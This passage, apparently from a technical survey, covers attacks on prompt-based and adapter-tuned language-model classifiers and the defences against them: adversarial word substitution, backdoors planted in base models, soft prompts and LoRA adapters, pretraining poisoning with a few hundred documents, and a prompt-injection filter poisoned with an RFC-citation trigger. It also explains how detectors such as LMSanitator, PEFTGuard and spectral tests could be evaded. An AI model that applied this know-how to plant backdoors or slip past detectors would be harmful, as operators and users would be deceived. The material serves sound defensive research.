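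The results did not support the remaining explanation, that templates help because the answer words are close in meaning to the labels. Replacing "true" and "false" with "jack" and "john" lowered accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler from 42.9% to 42.1%. This fits Le Scao and Rush's finding that a model with plenty of training data can learn arbitrary answer words. Empty or random templates also worked nearly as well as carefully written ones.

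### Several templates as a defence

About half of the advantage on BoolQ came from using four templates instead of one. The model reads each input in all four templates and averages each label's scores, so an attacker has to shift the average. Suppose the correct label leads by 2, 1, 3 and 2 under the four templates, an average of 2. If a changed word puts the correct label behind by 2 under the second template, that template alone would give the wrong answer, but the average lead is still 1.25. The defence is weaker when a change reduces the correct label's lead under every template.

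On BoolQ, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 35.9% with one template to 37.4% with two, 40.8% with three and 42.9% with four. On AG News, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 50.8%, 48.4% and 51.4%, so an extra template doesn't always help. Giving each label four answer words, such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid", raised BoolQ accuracy further, to 46.1%.

PET's results are consistent with this. It was 5.9 points more accurate than LM-BFF on the altered texts and 2.8 points less accurate on the original ones. However, PET also left out the demonstrations, which could explain part of the difference. Both defences need more computation per query, because the model must read each review four times, once for each template. PET also requires training and storing four models.

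### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Raman and colleagues tested how well people understand the altered texts by showing 250 BoolQ examples to graduate students in machine learning. A third were unaltered, and the rest had been altered and had fooled the researchers' most robust model. The students answered 85% of the unaltered questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the unaltered ones.

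Some of the apparent successes were therefore texts that mislead people too, so the scores somewhat understate the models' robustness. But the attack cut the model's accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%, and if 11% of the successful attacks changed the right answer, discounting them would raise accuracy under attack only to about 57%. Most of the altered texts also raised no suspicion, so a human moderator would not have caught them.

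### Training on altered inputs

*Adversarial training* is a more direct defence, in which the model practises on inputs made difficult for it. A program can't add a small number to a word, so it usually shifts the vectors that stand for the words instead. It first calculates a gradient *g* for the numbers in those vectors, as ordinary training does for the weights. It then moves every number by a small amount *ε* in the direction that increases the error:

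*δ* = *ε* · sign(*g*).

For a small shift, the error rises by about *ε* times the sum of the absolute values in *g*. If *g* is (3, −1, 2) and *ε* is 0.01, the shift is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the error rises by about 0.06. The program then updates the weights to reduce the error on the shifted input. Random shifts of the same size would change the error by about zero on average, which is why adversarial training usually teaches the model more than random noise does.

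Raman and colleagues combined a similar one-step form of adversarial training with templates. Accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler attack rose from 42.9% to 52.2%, while accuracy on unaltered questions fell by less than a point. Adversarial training with the standard output layer reached 39.0% under attack, lower than templates achieved without adversarial training. The combined method needed about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

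Adversarial training can also make a model forget useful things from pre-training. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, found that adversarial training moved the weights steadily further from their pre-trained values, and further still when they gave robustness more importance. Their remedy trains the model to produce features from which the pre-trained model's features can still be predicted. Most of the gain in robustness still came from adversarial training itself. With BERT on IMDb film reviews, accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose from 38.1% after ordinary fine-tuning to 74.8% after adversarial training, and to 77.2% with the remedy.

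These experiments updated all the weights. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) applied adversarial training to PEFT with little data. They trained DeBERTa-v3, another masked-word model, on a small part of Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, and tested it on clean queries and on queries with words replaced, deleted or swapped. Adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA and 9.7 with bottleneck adapters, but only 0.9 with full fine-tuning.

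Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is more effective when it can change only a few weights. Full fine-tuning may also have started from a higher score, with less room to improve. LoRA improved by 23.6 points on clean queries and by 17 to 19 on damaged ones, so the gap between clean and damaged text widened. The 19.6-point gain is therefore mostly not a gain in robustness, and the method seems mainly to help LoRA learn the task from few examples.

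Spelling errors need a different treatment because deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens, which changes its vectors far more than a small shift does. Cohen and colleagues therefore used the gradient to pick the most harmful single-character change from a list, and trained on that. When the model classified the relation between two words, this training raised accuracy from 60.7% to 65.1% with a letter deleted and from 56.8% to 62.8% with letters swapped, while accuracy on clean words stayed the same. All these test alterations were noise applied without regard to the model's weaknesses, so a tailored attack could do more damage.

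### When the instruction itself is altered

In a prompted classifier, the instruction can be altered as well as the input. One altered instruction can affect the answers to every input that follows it. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first known as PromptBench, attacks only the instruction, using seven methods adapted from attacks on inputs. The models it tested are now of historical interest only, but its comparison between types of prompt is still useful.

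Replacing words in the instruction lowered performance the most. The two word-replacement attacks lowered it by an average of 31% and 33% in the paper's results table, although the introduction says 39%. Attacks that introduced typing errors lowered it by 17% and 21%, and those that added irrelevant text by 11% and 12%. The average loss was 69% for Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is probably too low because, to limit costs, the researchers tested it only on instructions they had altered to fool ChatGPT.

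Performance fell by 21% on average with three demonstrations in the prompt and by 33% to 34% with none. This is probably because the demonstrations still show the task when the instruction is garbled. Zhu and colleagues did not test altered reviews, so their results don't show whether demonstrations protect against those.

Visitors to the ticket website can't normally edit its instruction, so these results are more useful for judging the effects of careless wording than the threat from attackers. Zhu and colleagues describe the altered prompts mainly as simulations of ordinary users' mistakes.

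### Larger models used without training

Raman and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion weights, partly because each attack took about a day on one processor. Nookala and colleagues' models were also small. The results of both studies may not carry over to the much larger models that operators now adapt with an instruction alone.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, using an instruction but no examples. An older attack that used typing errors, synonyms and unguided paraphrases had a success rate between 0% and 1.15% on every dataset. Small, unguided changes like those that fool BERT seem to have little effect on models of this size.

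Adapting the rewriting to each text was far more successful. With up to eight rounds of feedback from the target model, the stronger of the two methods fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of the texts it had first classified correctly, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3-70B on 61% to 100%. An attack on GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text, so altering a single scam message would be cheap, but altering a million different ones would cost about $70,000.

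These rates depend on another language model's judgement that the rewritten text kept its meaning, and that judgement was sometimes poor. Sultana and colleagues read the output of their simpler method on Llama and found many short fragments of the original message that the judging model had scored as similar. The highest success rate on GPT-4o, 97%, was for hate speech, where a rewrite could also succeed by removing the hatred. The experiment attacked only prompted models directly, so it can't show whether a fine-tuned classifier would have been harder to fool.

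GPT-4o and Llama 3 both date from 2024, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), a prompt injection added to the end of reviews lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 93.0% to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85.0%. The attack did not depend on the model misreading the review.

Simple alterations may also still work in some applications. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mamta and Cocarascu in which changes to words and characters caused failures even in fact-checkers built on modern language models. Fact-checkers often search for evidence before they judge a claim, so a misspelt name could make the search fail even if the language model would have recognised the name.

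## Does a backdoor in the base model survive adaptation?

Someone who publishes a base model can plant a backdoor in it before anyone adapts it, whereas attackers who alter reviews leave the model unchanged. Suppose the ticket website downloads a backdoored model from a public site, trains it on 32 labelled reviews and finds that it works well. The trigger may still control the labels the model assigns, even though the publisher never saw those reviews and didn't know that anyone would use the model for films.

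A backdoor can survive adaptation because the methods that need the fewest resources change the base model very little. They keep most of what it learned in pre-training, including anything harmful that someone put there.

### How a planted trigger acquires a label

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa-large without choosing a task. When this model fills a gap, it calculates its word scores from a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers continued the model's pre-training on 30,000 ordinary sentences, but with an extra goal. Whenever one of six rare tokens appeared, the vector at the gap had to match a fixed vector that they had chosen for that token. For a sentence *x* and a trigger *t*, the extra error was

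‖*h*(*x*, *t*) − *v*ₜ‖,

where *h* is the vector the model computes and *v*ₜ is the chosen one. The model also kept practising ordinary gap-filling, so it behaved normally on text without a trigger.

After this training, the model maps every sentence that contains a given trigger to nearly the same vector, regardless of the other words. An operator then fine-tunes the model with a template, a verbalizer and a few examples. Those examples don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning doesn't train the model to break this link, and the vector hardly changes. The verbalizer then turns that vector into a label, as it does for any other input.

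The publisher can't know in advance which label a trigger will produce, so the six vectors formed three opposite pairs. Suppose the lead of "great" over "terrible" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If *v* gives a lead of 3, then −*v* gives a lead of −3, so one trigger in the pair produces a positive label and the other a negative one. RoBERTa has another layer before the word scores, which makes the relationship less exact, but three pairs make it likely that each label has a trigger. The attacker can find out which trigger produces which label by posting a few reviews.

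Xu and colleagues tested the backdoored model on six tasks, including film reviews, fake news and hate speech, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The average attack success rate was 99.5%, and the lowest for any task was 98.1%. On fake product reviews, the backdoored model was 83.8% accurate on clean text, compared with 85.9% for a clean model. An operator with no clean model for comparison would not notice this gap. Training on up to 128 examples per class had little effect on the attack.

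An attack counted as successful if any of the six triggers changed a correct label to a wrong one. When there are only two labels, the wrong label is the one the attacker wants, but with four news topics, a success shows only that the attacker can cause an error, not choose the topic.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Xu and colleagues also looked for triggers in an untampered RoBERTa-large. They used a program to find short phrases that made the model worst at filling gaps in general text, then inserted these phrases into the inputs of fine-tuned classifiers that had not been used in the search. Strictly speaking, the results are adversarial examples, not backdoors. Many of the phrases looked like button and menu labels from web pages, probably because such fragments remained in the pre-training text after cleaning.

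The best set of five-token phrases had an average success rate of 49.9% against prompt-based fine-tuning. Five random words succeeded about 18% of the time, so part of the effect comes from adding irrelevant text. The phrases in the best set also worked about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT-large, a different base model. Unlike planted triggers, these phrases became less effective as the operator trained on more examples.

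For conventional fine-tuning with a new output layer, the corresponding search found phrases that worked about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for random words. The new layer uses a different vector, which represents the whole input, and Xu and colleagues observed that conventional fine-tuning moved this vector far from its original position. A phrase that disturbs the vector in the base model therefore may not disturb it after fine-tuning. However, this search had a different goal from the one used on gap-filling, and a better search might find stronger phrases.

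The attacker here studied only the public base model, whereas the attacker in Raman and colleagues' experiment queried the finished classifier to find its particular mistakes. This difference may explain their seemingly opposite result, that templates made classifiers harder to fool. A classifier that stays close to the base model keeps useful features from pre-training, which can protect it against an attacker who queries it, but it also keeps the base model's weaknesses, which can help an attacker who has studied that model. The two experiments also used very different amounts of training data.

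### How much training it takes to forget

That comparison with conventional fine-tuning covered only triggers found on a clean model. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested planted triggers in *LMSanitator* by putting a backdoor of the same general kind into RoBERTa-base and adapting the model to sort news articles. The attack success rate fell gradually with full fine-tuning as the training set grew, but stayed high with soft prompts. After training on 6,000 articles, the soft-prompt model still turned a triggered text into a vector close to the planted one, while the fully fine-tuned model's vector was far from it.

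Full fine-tuning gradually overwrites a backdoor through the same forgetting that damages a model's useful abilities, but a soft prompt leaves every weight of the base model unchanged. Full fine-tuning on 32 examples is unlikely to give much protection either, since Wei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which triggers lost much of their effect only beyond about 32,000 examples. LoRA also leaves the original matrices unchanged, so a backdoor could plausibly survive a short LoRA run, but neither study tested this.

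A backdoor doesn't always survive adaptation, even when the base model is frozen. Wei and colleagues tried 72 combinations of attack, model and task, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in 39 of them. In one of the failures, a backdoor in BERT-large worked only 11% of the time on RTE. Backdoors survived more often with soft prompts placed only at the input, where 20 of 24 cases had success rates above 99%, than with trained vectors at every layer, where 19 of 48 did. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model with more trained parameters relies less on its base. But they used one attack on the input-only prompts and two others on the rest, so the difference may come from the attacks.

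Tampering with a base model of this size takes little compute, because the attacker starts from a public model and doesn't have to repeat its pre-training. For RoBERTa-large, it took less than 70 minutes on one gaming graphics card. Persuading people to download the tampered model is harder.

### Other places to put a backdoor

Later attacks differ mainly in what the attacker has to control. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest training service. A customer uploads a small labelled dataset, and the service returns a trained model with a soft prompt that contains a backdoor. The small dataset makes the attack harder, because with only 32 examples, each poisoned one is a noticeable share of the training data. When Cai and colleagues adapted four older attacks to this setting, accuracy on clean text fell as the attacks became more successful.

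To choose its triggers, BadPrompt starts with words from examples that already have the attacker's preferred label. It keeps those that a clean classifier treats as strong evidence for that label and drops those that resemble examples with other labels. It then learns which of about 20 candidates suits each input. Cai and colleagues report that this beat the four older attacks by a large margin while preserving accuracy. Some of that success might not require a backdoor, because words that strongly suggest a positive review could also sway a clean classifier. Testing the same words on a clean classifier would show how much of the success depends on the backdoor.

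In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) left the base model unchanged and put the backdoor entirely in a trained prompt. They poisoned 5% of the training examples and optimised the trigger together with the prompt. Across six datasets and three base models, including the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the attack success rate was above 90%, and with soft prompts it was often 100%. The backdoored prompts were less accurate than clean ones, but always by less than 10%.

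The method also worked with prompts made of four real tokens, but some of these prompts performed poorly on the task itself. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, LLaMA reached only 46.5% accuracy with such a prompt. The attack's 93.2% success rate in that case is less worrying, since an operator who tested the prompt would have little reason to use it. The soft prompts were more accurate and harder to inspect.

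This attack is more realistic if people use prompts that others have trained. Yao and colleagues point to marketplaces where people trade prompts. Wei and colleagues object that soft prompts are meant to let people with few resources train their own, and they consider a tampered base model the more realistic threat. Attackers can also deliver backdoors in adapter files or through the demonstrations in a prompt.

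*NOTABLE* (2023) plants a backdoor in the base model and aims for it to transfer to other tasks and prompt styles. It ties each trigger to particular words instead of an arbitrary vector. For example, if a trigger pushes the model towards words with a negative meaning, an operator's verbalizer is likely to turn them into a negative label, even when the operator has chosen answer words other than those tied to the trigger.

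*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) introduced ProAttack, which uses the wording of the prompt as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to insert an odd word. The attacker uses one wording for some of the training examples that have the target label and another wording for all the other examples. The model learns to associate the first wording with the target label. Someone checking the training file would find that every example has the right label. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the first wording into the model's input, which is difficult if the operator writes the template.

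| Attack | What the attacker must control | Where the backdoor works |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vectors, from Xu and colleagues | The base model that operators download | Many tasks built on that base model |
| NOTABLE | The base model that operators download | Many tasks and styles of prompt |
| BadPrompt, from Cai and colleagues | The service that trains the customer's model | The customer's task |
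| PoisonPrompt, from Yao and colleagues | The trained prompt | One task, with the base model the prompt was made for |
| ProAttack | Some training examples, and the wording around later inputs | The task that the examples teach |

### Filtering odd words

If a trigger is a rare token in the middle of normal text, a program may be able to spot it. Xu and colleagues used a measure called *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. If the model gave the actual tokens in a text of *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

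perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The filter removes each word in turn, measures the perplexity of the remaining text, and deletes the word permanently if the perplexity fell.

On film reviews, the filter reduced the success rate of the best phrases found on a clean model from 62.6% to 14.4%. Planted triggers still worked 79.7% of the time, down from 99.9%. One reason may be that the attacker has six triggers and needs only one to get past the filter. The filter also removes useful words, and it lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.5 points for film reviews and 5 points for hate speech. It offers little protection against an attacker who chooses an ordinary word or phrase as the trigger.

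### Searching for the planted vector

LMSanitator looks for the fixed vector that a trigger produces, rather than the unknown trigger word, so it doesn't depend on the trigger looking odd. A program can approach this vector in small steps. LMSanitator inserts trainable vectors into ordinary sentences and adjusts them to move the model's output far from its usual value and make it nearly the same for every sentence. A planted trigger has both effects, which is rare for an ordinary word. If the search succeeds and the result passes some further checks, LMSanitator reports a backdoor.

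Wei and colleagues ran LMSanitator's search on 960 models, half of them clean, and classified 92.8% correctly. Accuracy was 98.0% for BERT-base but only 85.4% for RoBERTa-large, where the search missed 27 of 120 backdoored models. Across all the models, it missed 8.3% of the backdoored ones and raised a false alarm on 6.0% of the clean ones. At these rates, if one model in a hundred on a public site had a backdoor, only about 13% of the models that LMSanitator flagged would have one.

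An operator can also keep a suspect model and watch for the planted vector while the model runs. LMSanitator compares the signs of the numbers in the model's output with those in the planted vector, and raises an alarm if more than 80% match. It then deletes words from the input until the match disappears. This brought the attack success rate below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations of attack, model and task, and below 1% in 40 of those. The rate stayed above 15% in five. Clean accuracy hardly changed. These figures are a best case, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor the planted vectors that their search had missed. In a separate test, the search found 239 of 252.

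LMSanitator also assumes that the defender has access to the model's internal outputs and about 2,000 clean sentences. Its monitoring relies on a frozen base model, since full fine-tuning can change the planted vector. Most importantly, the method looks for a trigger that maps every sentence to the same vector, so it isn't designed to find a backdoor like PoisonPrompt's, which is in the trained prompt.

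An attacker who knows how the search works can also avoid it, but doing so weakens the attack. Wei and colleagues trained backdoors whose outputs were more scattered. In one series, the search caught every model when the attack worked 99% of the time. With more scattering, the search caught only 3% of models, but the attack worked 41% of the time and a given trigger produced its intended label 18% of the time.

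### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

These attacks require control of a model, a prompt or a labelled dataset, whereas poisoning the pre-training text only requires publishing documents on web pages that developers will collect. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

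In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

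With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights, and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it never trains the model to respond to the trigger differently.

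The number 250 is specific to this experiment and isn't a general threshold. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number depended heavily on the learning rate, rising from 20 to 90 on the smallest training set when they reduced the rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with the amount of clean data when the other settings stay the same.

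### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues chose two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching languages, partly because they could measure them during pre-training. They could not measure during pre-training whether a backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training will often continue harmful text anyway. They instead planted this backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They did not test models larger than 13 billion weights or establish how many documents an attacker would need to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as making a software agent take a harmful action only in certain circumstances.

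A backdoor from the pre-training text also has to survive everything the developer does next, which may include far more training than an operator's few examples provide. When the researchers continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. They then imitated safety training by giving backdoored models German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

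Other studies that Souly and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to seven billion weights, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, although its researchers had planted them after pre-training. The imitation safety training also targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a real developer may not be able to do. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no obvious reason to train against a behaviour they have never seen.

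## Can a downloaded adapter be trusted?

A developer's later training can weaken a backdoor that came from the pre-training text. But an operator who downloads an adapter usually deploys it without further training, so any backdoor in the file is deployed unchanged.

Adapters are also easy to publish. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 in January 2024. By May 2026, public sites hosted hundreds of thousands, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Base models mostly come from established organisations, but adapters typically come from individual developers, and no official body certifies them.

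### How a backdoor travels with a useful skill

A backdoor can be a very short rule, such as "if this phrase appears, answer 'harmless'", so it fits easily in a small file. It can also pass from one adapter to another. Operators sometimes merge adapters to combine their skills, and the simplest way is to add both changes to the base weights:

*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂.

Because the sum includes everything in both files, a backdoor in either one can carry over to the merged model along with the useful skill, although the two changes may also interfere with each other. Sun and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily combined backdoored adapters with benign ones.

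An attacker can even add a backdoor to someone else's adapter without its original training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced the missing data with generated inputs and the adapter's own answers. They used these to train a poisoned version, then merged it with the original in a way that preserved ordinary performance. This worked on six public adapters, including one for medical questions and one for masking personal details.

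### Poisoning a security filter

Lelle trained LoRA adapters that sort prompts into prompt injections and harmless requests. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights and a training set of 546 examples. Lelle poisoned the training data by adding copies of injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "harmless". (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) Anyone who knew the phrase could then get an injection past the filter.

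The table shows how often this worked. An asterisk marks a single training run, and the other figures are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success, 1.5 billion weights | Attack success, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100%* | 100%* |

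The smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples to pass 90%, and the larger one needed at most 15. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95% or higher, about the same as for clean adapters. Lelle never varied the number of clean examples, so the experiment can't show whether the proportion of poisoned examples matters or only their number. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more.

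Adapter size had some effect on the attack. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A low rank may therefore weaken a backdoor without harming the task, but Lelle didn't test whether more poisoned examples would raise the success rate at rank 8.

Results varied widely between runs when the backdoor was only partly learned. With five poisoned examples, three runs on the larger model gave success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%. Lelle attributes much of this variation to which injections the attacker happens to poison. But the runs also differed in starting weights and example order, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The variation gives operators little protection, because an attacker can train several adapters and publish the one that works best.

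The backdoor also responded to phrases that weren't in the training data. After training on 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model let through 96% of injections that began with other RFC citations of the same form. It let through only 17% of those that cited other technical standards in that form, so it had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

Llama 3.2, with one billion weights, learned something different from the same data. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, openings that began with the letters "per" set it off 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other openings. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked. When Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of common words, Qwen responded to close variants of it and almost nothing else. So knowing the trigger phrase is not enough to predict what else will set off the backdoor.

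### Testing what an adapter does

An operator can look for a backdoor by running the adapter on test inputs or by inspecting its weights. The table gives the main results for one behavioural test and three weight-based tests, including one from *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters wrongly flagged |
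|---|---|---|
| Suspicious openings (Lelle) | 30 of 30 with RFC citations on the list, 25 or 26 of 30 without | 0 of 4 |
| Variation in the size of weight changes (Lelle) | 30 of 30 on the 1.5-billion-weight model | 0 of 4 |
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | 98.3% to 100% accuracy over clean and backdoored adapters together | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Spectral method (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 of 50 on each of three base models | 0 of 50 on each |

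For the behavioural test, Lelle put 21 different openings in front of known injections. For each opening, *r* is the share of injections that the adapter labels harmless. The test uses the average of these shares and the gap between the highest and the average:

gap = max(*r*) − mean(*r*).

If half the injections succeed with one opening and none succeed with the other 20, the average success rate is only 2.4%, but the gap between that one opening and the average is 47.6 points. A backdoor triggered by many openings raises the average instead.

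The test doesn't need the exact trigger, but it works best with something similar. Without any RFC citations on the list, it missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor was unreliable. The longer trigger was much harder to find. With nothing similar on the list, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 1.9 to 3.1 points, and a clean one had a gap of 2.9. The average worked slightly better and clearly flagged two of the three. An attacker who knows the list can therefore choose a trigger unlike anything on it.

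The false-alarm figure is weak evidence because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the same four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. If clean adapters differ only by chance, a fifth would score higher than the other four one time in five. In a later test with 45 openings, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, above the original threshold of 2.5.

The thresholds did carry over to the larger Qwen model and Llama, where they correctly classified nine backdoored adapters and two clean ones, though again with similar phrases on the list. All these adapters sorted prompts into two classes, where a wrong label is easy to recognise. An adapter that writes free text could misbehave in many more ways, and the operator would need some idea of what to look for.

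### Inspecting the weights

Weight-based tests don't require guessing the trigger. Lelle measured the size of the change an adapter makes to each of 196 weight matrices, then calculated how much those sizes varied. On the smaller Qwen model, they varied more in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one.

The method failed on the larger model. The best of 19 weight statistics caught only 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. Poisoning shifted the original measure by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that standard deviation on the larger one, so ordinary differences between training runs hid the shift.

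The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other ranks, it missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and wrongly flagged all three clean ones at rank 32.

PEFTGuard learns from examples to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose. PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's low-rank matrices to get the full change to the base weights, so that adapters of different ranks have the same shape. For a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, this gives 64 matrices with about a billion numbers in total. A neural network compresses these matrices and classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

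On adapters for film reviews, four earlier detectors that run the model were 50% to 88% accurate, compared with 99% for PEFTGuard. However, some of them were designed for other kinds of model or trigger, so this comparison doesn't show that weight-based tests are always better. The accuracy figures also combine missed backdoors with false alarms. If half the adapters in a test are clean and accuracy is 98.3%, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.4%.

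The spectral method reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. It examines the changes to four attention matrices in one late layer and treats each change as a sum of rank-1 pieces with strengths *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. One of its five measurements for each matrix is the share of the total strength in the strongest piece:

*E* = *σ*₁/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*ᵣ).

If the pieces have strengths of 6, 1 and 1, the strongest piece's share of the total is 0.75, while strengths of 3, 3 and 2 give 0.375. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few pieces because it links one trigger to one response. The other measurements are the strength of the strongest piece, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strength is spread, and whether a few individual weights changed unusually far. A simple statistical model combines all 20 numbers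 into a score.

It raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the true rate for that base model could still be nearly 6%. That would mean almost 6,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters. Each base model also needs its own calibration, for which the researchers used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. A large hosting site could do this once for each popular base model, but few individual operators would.

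Lelle's results cast some doubt on the idea of concentration. A single measure of how far one piece dominated could tell a random backdoored adapter from a random clean one only 52% to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data, *E* alone did so 75% to 83% of the time. Their adapters appear to have changed only one layer, which would force the whole backdoor into a few matrices, whereas Lelle's changed every layer. The spectral method therefore needs testing on adapters that cover the whole model, as many real ones do.

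### What an informed attacker could change

Both PEFTGuard and the spectral method examine only attention matrices, but a backdoor can depend mainly on the feed-forward part of each layer. In one backdoored adapter, Lelle replaced the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter, and attack success fell from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for an attention matrix never brought it below 47%. An attacker might therefore evade both tests by keeping the attention changes ordinary and putting the backdoor in the feed-forward matrices, though Lelle didn't try this in the experiment.

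Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train an adapter to spread the malicious change over more matrices or more pieces. They expect this to make the backdoor less effective but didn't test it. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against five methods of disguising an adapter, ranging from random noise to changes calculated to fool the classifier, and report that it remained robust. Chen and colleagues report that their merged adapters were harder for existing defences to detect, so robustness to added noise may not extend to other disguises.

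An operator must test an adapter at the numerical precision it will run in. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter can behave well with the full-precision base model, then make the decisions an attacker chose once the operator stores the base weights in fewer bits to save memory.

An operator who finds a backdoor may be able to remove it. Sun and colleagues had the most success with *fine-mixing*, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones and then trains on clean examples. With 5,000 clean film reviews, it reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2% and left ordinary accuracy at 96.1%. An operator with that many trustworthy examples could instead discard the suspect adapter and train a new one.

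### What provenance records can add

A provenance record lists who made an adapter, which base model and data they used, and how they trained it. It can include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature can link the file to its publisher. The hash and signature together let an operator distinguish the publisher's original from a doctored copy. If someone later finds a backdoor, good records also help operators identify merged models that contain the adapter.

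A signature and a description don't prove that the publisher is honest, because a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored file and describe it falsely. Publishing the training data helps only if the data is complete, and the publisher could leave out the 23 poisoned examples. An operator could retrain the adapter from the published data and compare the two files, but they would also differ if training started from different weights. On Lelle's larger model, changing the starting weights made more difference than the poison did.

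Many adapters lack even this information. In Chen and colleagues' survey, about 89% either had no released training data or came directly from public datasets. Basic records are still useful for testing, because setting the threshold for a weight-based test requires knowing the correct base model and rank.

An operator with a few dozen trustworthy labelled examples may not need to download an adapter. Training a small one takes little compute, and the operator then has only the base model and the examples to check.

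## What can a few poisoned examples in the prompt do?

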